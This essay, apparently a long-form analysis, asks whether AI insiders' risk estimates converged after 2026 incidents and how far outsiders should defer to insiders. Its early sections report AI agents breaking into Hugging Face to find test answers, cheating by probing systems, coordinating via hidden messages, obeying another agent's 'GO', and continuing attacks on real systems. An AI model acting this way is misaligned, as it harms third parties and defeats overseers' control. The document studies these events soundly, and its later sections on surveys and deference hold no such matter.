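When the institute introduced the dashboard, it contrasted the experts' figures with Dario Amodei's 25%. It described his figure as the chance of extinction within the next few decades, but he had meant a broader outcome and given no date. If even forecasting researchers confuse these outcomes, newspaper reports are a poor way to tell whether estimates are converging.

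### How the labs interpreted the break-ins

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, were looking for answers to a very hard cybersecurity test. Most of them were supposed to work alone, but they found ways to leave messages for one another. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) called the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident" and concluded that security and safety must keep pace with what models can do.

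Five weeks later, OpenAI's emphasis had changed. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the models' behaviour misaligned and the incident a "warning shot" for the company and the world. OpenAI's investigators had found that attempts to cheat by probing the surrounding computer systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training then reinforced them. Agents had taken on goals from other agents. One noted that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, but carried on after another agent posted the word "GO". Other agents refused to take part.

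OpenAI also published facts that support a calmer reading. It had run the test without the safeguards it uses for customers. With ChatGPT's usual instructions and software in place, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold. OpenAI's system for monitoring models' reasoning was not running on these tests, and the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The test also made trouble more likely, because 198 of its 898 tasks were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the agents had no safe way to give up. People who think AI is dangerous and people who think companies are careless can both quote this report accurately.

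It also shows that evidence can spread slowly inside a lab. In late May, one team at OpenAI noticed an agent leaving messages and using the internet without permission. In early July, the agents overloaded an internal system, and the leaders who dealt with the outage did not know about the messages or understand their significance. If OpenAI's leaders could miss this for more than a month, some disagreement between colleagues probably comes from differences in what they have seen.

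Outsiders disagreed too. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar called OpenAI's case "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and thought that long-established security practices still decided the outcome. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI, investigated independently. One of the investigators, giving a personal view in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The two writers did not have quite the same evidence, because McKerchar wrote in July, before OpenAI and the investigators published their findings.

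Meta and Google reported similar incidents. But the clearest record of a change of interpretation comes from Anthropic, which searched 141,006 of its own test runs after OpenAI's disclosure. It found three incidents in which Claude had got into real organisations' systems. Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, classed the incidents as mainly operational failures because Anthropic thought the models had believed, arguably reasonably, that the real systems were part of the exercise. Anthropic was also encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped once it recognised that its target was real.

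A deeper analysis was under way by August 31, when Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). TechSpot quoted the company as blaming a "failure of operational security" while conceding that its models were not "perfectly aligned".

On September 9, Anthropic withdrew much of its first account. Its researchers had restarted the models from points partway through the incidents and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the targets were real. If a mistaken belief had caused the attacks, the models should then have stopped. For Mythos 5, the model in the most serious case, the edits made little difference until the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same outputs one at a time, without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The model that had stopped in the July account kept attacking in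 most reruns, so it may have stopped by chance. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

Experiments of this kind can help people choose between explanations when more incidents can't. Anthropic's reruns tested two explanations that predicted different results, and the company changed its mind because of what it found.

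Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks, and it does not regard their behavior as a new kind of misalignment. In a simulated version of one task, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did similar things about 30% of the time. This leaves room for disagreement, because people can find the result reassuring since the rate fell or worrying since it is still about 30%. Anthropic says uncertainty about its test setup makes it hard to know how worrying the lower figure is.

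OpenAI and Anthropic therefore came to similar conclusions within two weeks of each other, after each had first emphasised security. Their views did converge, but only on what existing models did in a few tests. Neither company gave a new probability of catastrophe with its findings.

### The letter on pacing

The *Pacing the Frontier* letter came out on July 27, six days after OpenAI's disclosure and three days before Anthropic's. Its signers wrote that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They saw "a real risk" that AI's capabilities would then accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems. They wanted the US government to back work on tools for slowing frontier AI development because the world might need "the option to buy time", but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

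Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) includes the full text, along with endorsements by Anthropic and OpenAI. Besides Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, the signers included Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. The published lists of p(doom) estimates have nothing from Zhao, so his signature is useful evidence. It suggests that he takes the possibility of losing control seriously, but it doesn't show how likely he thinks it is.

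In *Pacing the Frontier*, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signers on July 28, when it had 1,134 names, and almost a quarter had signed anonymously. That evening the researcher Andrew Trask took slightly later counts of signers at each company and divided them by the number of people LinkedIn showed working there. Mowshowitz reproduced the results.

| Company | Signers in the copied list | Signers in Trask's count | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
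|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 191 | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | – | – | – |

Mowshowitz noted that xAI was the only lab conspicuously missing. This could mean that its staff are unworried, that nobody asked them to sign, or that they feared the consequences. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, has a fairly high estimate of the risk, so the first explanation is less obvious than it would be if he dismissed the danger.

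The percentages are less precise than they look. LinkedIn relies on people to keep their profiles up to date, and its totals include sales staff and recruiters, who may never have heard of the letter before it came out. Google's staff total seems to cover only Google DeepMind, while the signers include people from elsewhere in Google, such as its cloud business, so DeepMind's true share is probably below 1.9%. For Meta, dividing 62 by the whole workforce would tell us little, because most of its staff don't build frontier models.

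Recruitment was also uneven. Mowshowitz thought the organisers had concentrated on senior people, and that far more than 4% of the best-known researchers had signed. At Anthropic, the chief executive and several cofounders signed the letter, which must have made signing feel safe, and perhaps expected. Anthropic also attracts people who already worry about AI, and that alone could have produced a higher share of signatories there. More than 90% of its staff had not signed by that evening, no doubt including many who fully agreed with the letter.

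The text committed its signers to little, as their comments show. Three people at OpenAI signed it, though they could hardly have agreed on a probability of catastrophe. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, did not know whether or when slowing AI might be necessary, but thought it negligent not to have a plan. Leo Gao wrote that the world was in "a deadly race" and that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". Vie McCoy opposed stopping and looked forward to "a thousand beautiful futures" alongside many superintelligences.

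Nate Soares of MIRI complained that readers of the letter would take "emerging risks" to mean today's models breaking out of their enclosures, while signers could privately mean the replacement of humanity. He thinks experts disagree about whether the chance that AI destroys civilization is 2% to 20% or above 90%, and that the opening line, that a better future "is not guaranteed", hides this disagreement. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was as ambiguous as possible but thought this was the right choice, because a blunter letter would have had fewer signers. Both are probably right, since the ambiguity helps the letter politically but makes it much harder to learn from it what insiders think.

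### When bad news lowers an estimate

Mowshowitz wrote that the letter noticeably increased his hope that humanity would survive. Daniel Kokotajlo also became more optimistic, largely because of the letter. Both were reacting to how other people had responded to the danger, as were the worried participants of 2023 who relaxed a little after GPT-4.

An alarming incident can therefore push an estimate in both directions. In a hypothetical example, a researcher thinks there is a 40% chance that advanced AI will turn out to be seriously misaligned, and a 50% chance that society will fail to deal with it if it does:

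chance of catastrophe = 40% × 50% = 20%

After the break-ins, the researcher raises the chance of misalignment to 60%. But the strength of the reaction surprises them, so they lower the chance that society will fail to 30%:

chance of catastrophe = 60% × 30% = 18%

This person has become much more worried about AI systems but slightly less worried about catastrophe. A colleague who saw the same events but thinks that letters achieve nothing would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 20% to 30%. The two estimates would have moved apart even though both people agree completely about the models.

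In May, some of the panel's forecasters expected warning events to bring protective rules, and others did not. The incidents tested that expectation as well as the models, but it will take longer to learn whether protective rules follow.

### September's warnings

On September 6, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published an essay called "An Alien Mind". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that he believed no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up responsibly at full speed for much longer. He also wrote that racing ahead whatever the consequences seems absurd "once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes". Two days later Jacob Coxon accused OpenAI's staff of not having internalized those stakes, although Pachocki had just said in public that he had.

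Pachocki's judgment matters because he knows OpenAI's private evidence as well as anyone and did not exempt his own company. It closely matches Evan Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, so senior people at two rival labs agree that current methods are not good enough for future systems. Hubinger attached a probability to his view, but Pachocki's essay, as Axios quoted it, is about how fast AI development can responsibly go.

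Paul Christiano sounds more alarmed in his September warning about losing control of AI in the very near term than he did when he gave his 2023 figures, and he may be. But those figures depended mostly on the arrival of powerful AI, which then seemed further away. If he now expects it within a few years, he may think the danger is closer but no larger. His willingness to join the board of OpenAI's foundation also suggests that he still thinks the company's choices can affect the outcome.

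In the same week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause on the grounds that "the Chinese won't pause", without arguing that the labs were exaggerating. He thought falling behind China would be worse, and no incident report from OpenAI or Anthropic could resolve that disagreement.

Some cooperation followed between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, in the form of joint safety work and a planned standards body. OpenAI had also acted alone. In August it paused reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release, and on August 26 it said its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. But about two days later it began training the more powerful model that it told reporters about in September. The two decisions may be consistent, since the hold covered only one kind of training, but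 they show that favouring caution can fall far short of slowing down.

The labs' lobbying is another reason for doubt. Axios reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator and critic of the industry, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. OpenAI could reply that it prefers national and international rules to a patchwork of state laws. Still, one might expect a company that believed it was close to losing control of its systems to welcome outside audits, whichever government required them.

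### Agreement on policy without agreement on risk

To show that estimates had converged, we would need the same people's probabilities for the same event before and after the incidents. Almost no insider has published both. Amodei gave his 25% estimate ten months before OpenAI's disclosure, and Pachocki and Sam Altman have never given a figure. There is no good evidence that insiders' estimates moved closer together or further apart in 2026.

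Policy views did converge, within limits. Well over a thousand people from at least four of the five labs supported preparing to slow down, and two of the companies endorsed the idea. But preparing involves little sacrifice, and people with very different risk estimates can favour it. If the tools removed a tenth of the risk of extinction, they would lower it by 2.5 percentage points for someone who puts it at 25%, and by 0.1 points for someone who puts it at 1%. With about 8 billion people alive, even the smaller reduction would save 8 million lives on average. One of the sceptics in the 2023 experiment made the same argument, writing that a 1% and a 25% chance of losing most of humanity were both "too damn high" and called for the same response.

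An actual slowdown would expose the disagreement again. Suppose a long delay meant that new medicines arrived too late for 20 million people. Someone who puts the risk at 1% would expect the delay to save only 8 million lives and would oppose it, while someone who puts it at 25% would expect it to save 200 million and would support it. The signers' agreement on the letter is therefore weak evidence that they would stay united when someone proposed using the tools.

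The response to the incident reports fits evidence of moderate strength. The reports changed how two labs described their own models and helped make a modest request respectable, but left room for disagreement about what superintelligence would do. If estimates at all the labs had jumped to similar levels, this would have been strong evidence that the reports were close to decisive, and that the few people who knew their contents earlier had been far ahead of the public. If people had changed neither their estimates nor their policies, the natural conclusion would have been that everyone interprets incidents through views they already hold.

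The Forecasting Research Institute could learn more by asking the same panel its May questions again. If the experts' estimate for 2100 had risen from 5% to, say, 10%, the change would measure how much public news about the incidents had shifted informed outsiders' views. Nobody has asked a comparable group of insiders these questions.

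## How far should outsiders defer to insiders who disagree?

Outsiders have to decide how much weight to give people like Evan Hubinger and Yann LeCun, who know the technology well and contradict each other. Any private knowledge that insiders have in common should make their answers, as a group, differ from those of similar outsiders. Measuring that difference would require asking both groups the same question, but there seems to be no large survey that asks about extinction and reports the answers of frontier-lab staff separately.

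### Surveys of researchers

The best-known figures come from surveys of AI researchers that Katja Grace leads at AI Impacts. Nolan noted that in 2022 the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, but 10% when asked specifically about this happening because humans lost control of AI. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the second figure should have been lower. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered a version of the first question in the 2023 survey, and that their median was again 5%, with a mean of 16.2%.

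Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main association of AI researchers, was among roughly 20,000 people invited to take the survey in 2023. He declined, and told Scientific American in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many questions came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Grace has since answered critics at length in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Whoever is right about the method, both surveys are too old to show what researchers think after the events of 2026.

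*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a University College London survey of 4,260 researchers who had published AI papers. Respondents could write in the one thing that most worried them about AI. Only 3.4% named existential risk and 4.0% named alignment and control, while 10.6% named malicious use. *Nature* covered the result in April 2026, and a website reported it under the headline *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse*. The headline is wrong, because a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could still worry most about misinformation. The responses also date from June and July 2024, and 77% of the respondents worked at universities or research organisations.

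O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in companies were more likely than other researchers to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and to name hype as their main worry (7% against 4%). The paper reports no difference between sectors on existential risk. This is not the pattern one would expect if people in industry had alarming private evidence in mid-2024. But the company group includes researchers at any firm, and staff at the five labs were probably a small minority of it.

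Other surveys have the same gap. In *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute reported no systematic differences between the computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals on its panel, but industry professionals are again a much wider group than lab staff. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the 272 experts who gave a 12% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 included only nine people from frontier AI companies.

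*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) comes closer to the right comparison. It draws on interviews in August and September 2025 with 25 researchers, including seven at frontier labs, four who had left one, and nine academics. Most of the lab researchers saw a fairly clear path to AI that automates AI research, while the academics more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas. The four who had left labs were divided, although they had once had similar access.

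In a sense that is a shared shift, but it concerns how AI will improve, not how likely it is to kill people. Participants offered several explanations. A former lab researcher attributed it to "first-person experience of how fast things have gone". Others said that "deep believers" leave universities for the labs, or that labs exaggerate because they answer to investors. The academics may also be holding back. One PhD student said that raising such ideas in a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Each explanation would account for the gap that Field and colleagues found, and we can't tell from 25 interviews which are correct.

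Selection alone can produce a much larger gap than the one between insiders and other researchers. Before a public event at Harvard on existential risk from AI, the organisers asked the audience a version of the AI Impacts question. The median answer was in the 40–60% range, and the midpoint, 50%, has 19 times the odds of the researchers' 5%. Different wording and the two years between the surveys account for some of this difference, but the audience presumably had no access to lab secrets. Hubinger's minimum of 10% has only about twice the odds of 5%, and a gap that small could easily come from who chooses to work at a lab.

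### The case against deference

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for criticising AI hype, think journalists and policymakers should "end the deference to insiders' views" about the future of technology. They made this argument with Benedikt Ströbl in December 2024, after reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into trouble with their next models. Industry leaders had promised that larger models would keep bringing large gains, but several abruptly changed their story.

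Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor accept that insiders have private information, such as how well unreleased models perform. But they put this advantage at a few months at most, because many companies are close to the state of the art and some share much of their work. That matters little in a three-year forecast. They think outsiders overestimate what the labs privately know about safety even more. Insiders used to hint that people would worry if they knew what the labs knew, but when whistleblowers came forward, they were "mostly relying on the same kind of speculation that everyone else does". The essay makes an exception for what whistleblowers revealed about OpenAI's safety processes.

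Narayanan and colleagues also give little weight to insiders' technical skill, because universities have plenty of it and a forecast also depends on business and on what societies will tolerate. Industry leaders were too optimistic about self-driving cars for most of a decade. Insiders also have reasons to say what suits them. Narayanan and colleagues point to Ilya Sutskever, who promoted scaling while OpenAI needed money and discussed scaling's limits after founding a startup with far less computing power.

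Narayanan and Kapoor also argue, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, that nobody has a sound method for estimating p(doom). An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining the frequency of small impacts with physics, but AI has no comparable theory. That leaves personal judgment, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

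A forecaster's track record reveals very little about how well they estimate the risk of rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who knows it too but never gives a forecast below 1%. The second overstates every risk below 1%, some of them enormously. Telling the two apart by their scores with 95% confidence would take about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and about a trillion under another. So an insider could be excellent at predicting next year's models and still exaggerate the risk of extinction a thousandfold without anyone noticing.

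A reader replied under the essay that uncertainty cuts both ways, so nobody can be confident that restricting AI would do more harm than good either. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people who want governments to limit others' freedom have to justify their numbers, and that governments should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025) lists some policies that people with very different expectations accept, including independent audits and transparency from developers. Their rule is reasonable for governments, but it doesn't tell a private person what to believe. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University agrees that there is little empirical evidence, but says that experts' subjective judgment may still be the best evidence available. Lohn recommends supplementing it with other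 ways of expressing uncertainty.

### The case for deference

Insiders see new abilities first, and outsiders have recently been too slow to expect them. In 2025 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. OpenAI published its solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) also noted that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of lab leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The people who expected faster progress were closer on the Millennium Prize question, though it is only one question and an early success doesn't refute a 60% forecast.

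People at rival labs now express the same worry. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. That is close to what Hubinger said at Anthropic. Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, wrote about wondering "for the first time" whether things were moving too fast, and about not being sure. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) notes that Clark posted this a few hours before Jacob Coxon resigned, so it wasn't a reaction to the resignation.

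In November 2026 Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their most capable internal models could be safely released (relayed in Parekh 2026, *The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It*). These employees are worried about models they can use and the public can't, which makes their concern harder to dismiss as general speculation. However, someone could think a model is unsafe to release because criminals would misuse it, and still think extinction very unlikely.

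The same report weakens the claim that insiders are only a few months ahead. A lab that never releases its best model keeps its lead longer. Field and colleagues asked their participants whether labs would release models capable of doing AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected labs to keep these models internal and only a fifth expected a public release. If such models also speed up research, a few months' lead will cover more progress than it did in 2024.

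Sceptics can reply that people at different labs read the same essays, know one another and move between labs, so their agreement may be weaker evidence than it looks. Public attention is also a poor guide to how much new evidence a warning contains. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, attributes the reach of Coxon's message to the mood that the year's public events had already created and to the fact that "fear sells".

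Narayanan and Kapoor now concede more about AI capabilities. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect rapid improvement to continue and take self-improving AI seriously, but want to test it in public. In their first tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers written by AI agents. Tests like these let outsiders check insiders' claims instead of trusting them. An insider could still object that the models outsiders test are less advanced than the ones causing the alarm.

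### Disagreement between equals

Philosophers have long argued about a simpler version of this problem. In an example by David Christensen, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 each while the other gets $45. Christensen thinks both should become much less confident in their answers. This is a conciliatory view. The best-known view of this kind is Adam Elga's equal weight view, under which people should give a peer's opinion as much weight as their own. A peer is someone they would have thought, before the disagreement, just as likely to be right. Under steadfast views, such as one Thomas Kelly has defended, what the evidence supports matters more, so if the friend who said $43 added correctly, that friend can reasonably keep that answer.

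Both views are advice for the people who disagree, but an outsider watching Hubinger and LeCun has no calculation of their own to defend. A conciliatory outsider who thinks the two equally reliable should end up somewhere between them, though the conciliatory view doesn't determine exactly where. If one insider's estimate is 25% and another's is 1%, the plain average is 13%, but averaging the logarithms of their odds gives about 5.5%.

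A philosopher who holds the steadfast view would tell the outsider to examine the arguments, because one insider may have assessed the evidence better. An academic AI researcher can do that with the public evidence, but most people can't. Steadfastness offers them little, since it favours only those who have assessed the evidence well.

Elga noticed that people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related questions too, so they don't regard each other as peers. Similarly, LeCun and the worried insiders disagree about how far language models can go and whether an AI would want power, which gives each side a reason to discount the other. An outsider with no view on those questions has no such reason to discount either side.

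Alvin Goldman suggested in 2001 that a novice deciding which experts to trust can look at their track records and interests, how well they answer each other, and how many other experts agree with them. But counting experts can mislead, because a thousand followers who repeat whatever their guru believes add no evidence beyond the guru's own word.

### Five alarmed insiders

Suppose that an outsider thinks there is a 3% chance of catastrophe, which is odds of 3 to 97, and then hears five insiders say they are alarmed. Each report has a likelihood ratio of 2. If the reports are independent, the outsider multiplies by 2 five times:

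new odds = (3 to 97) × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 96 to 97, or about 50%

Independent means that, if we already knew whether a catastrophe was coming, one insider's alarm would tell us nothing about whether another was alarmed. If all five are relying on one source, such as the same internal test, the outsider has heard one piece of evidence five times and should multiply by 2 only once:

new odds = (3 to 97) × 2 = 6 to 97, or about 6%

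The answer is also about 6% if the five are independent but split, with three alarmed and two equally reassuring (likelihood ratios of 1/2). The two reassuring reports cancel two of the alarmed ones, leaving a single alarmed report. Unanimous alarm based on one source is therefore no stronger evidence than a three-to-two split among people who looked separately.

| What the outsider hears | Combined likelihood ratio | New estimate |
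|---|---|---|
| Five alarmed, all independent | 32 | 50% |
| Five alarmed, relying on two independent sources | 4 | 11% |
| Five alarmed, relying on one source | 2 | 6% |
| Three alarmed and two reassuring, all independent | 2 | 6% |
| Five who would probably have been alarmed anyway | 1.3 | 4% |

Real insiders probably fall between the first and third rows. Nanda and Hubinger have used different unreleased models, but they have read many of the same papers and incident reports. An outsider who has also read these should count only the evidence that the insiders' alarm adds.

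The last row is for people who were worried before they joined a lab. If such a person would be alarmed 95% of the time when a catastrophe was coming and 90% of the time when it wasn't, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.06, and even five such people would barely change an outsider's estimate. Alarm from someone who had been calm for years is stronger evidence. Clark's "for the first time" may therefore be stronger evidence than a high probability estimate from someone who was already worried when they joined a lab, though Clark gave no probability and admitted to being unsure.

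Outsiders also need to account for insiders who stay silent. An outsider who hears from three alarmed insiders and ignores two quiet ones will multiply the odds by 8 and reach about 20%. If the two kept quiet because they saw nothing to worry about, the right answer is still 6%. Calm people have little reason to post, so outsiders who only count posts will tend to overestimate the danger. If the quiet insiders are worried but afraid for their jobs, those outsiders will tend to underestimate it.

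### Deferring on part of the question

The outsider doesn't have to trust insiders equally on everything. Suppose that the 3% came from a 20% chance that superintelligence arrives by 2040 and a 15% chance that it would then cause a catastrophe:

20% × 15% = 3%

Insiders know more than outsiders about how fast models are improving. If they persuade the outsider to raise the 20% to 60%, the estimate becomes 9%, even if the outsider ignores everything they say about what superintelligence would do. Labs have commercial reasons to exaggerate their progress, but outsiders can check many of their claims about it within a year or two.

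Insiders have no such advantage on the 15% figure. An outsider who raised it because of Hubinger's view would need a reason not to lower it because of LeCun's.
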